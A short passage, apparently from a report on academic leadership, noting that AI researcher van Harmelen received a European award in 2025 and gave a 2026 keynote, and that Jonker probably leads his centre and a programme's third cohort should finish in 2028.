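Van Harmelen remained active in research. He received a European award for services to AI in October 2025 and gave a keynote lecture in Spain in March 2026. Jonker very probably still leads the centre, because the news list of van Harmelen's research group runs to October 2026 and includes her appointment but no later change. Some university pages still name him as the programme's leader, but they appear to be out of date. If the third cohort stays on schedule, it will finish in 2028, about a year before the grant ends.
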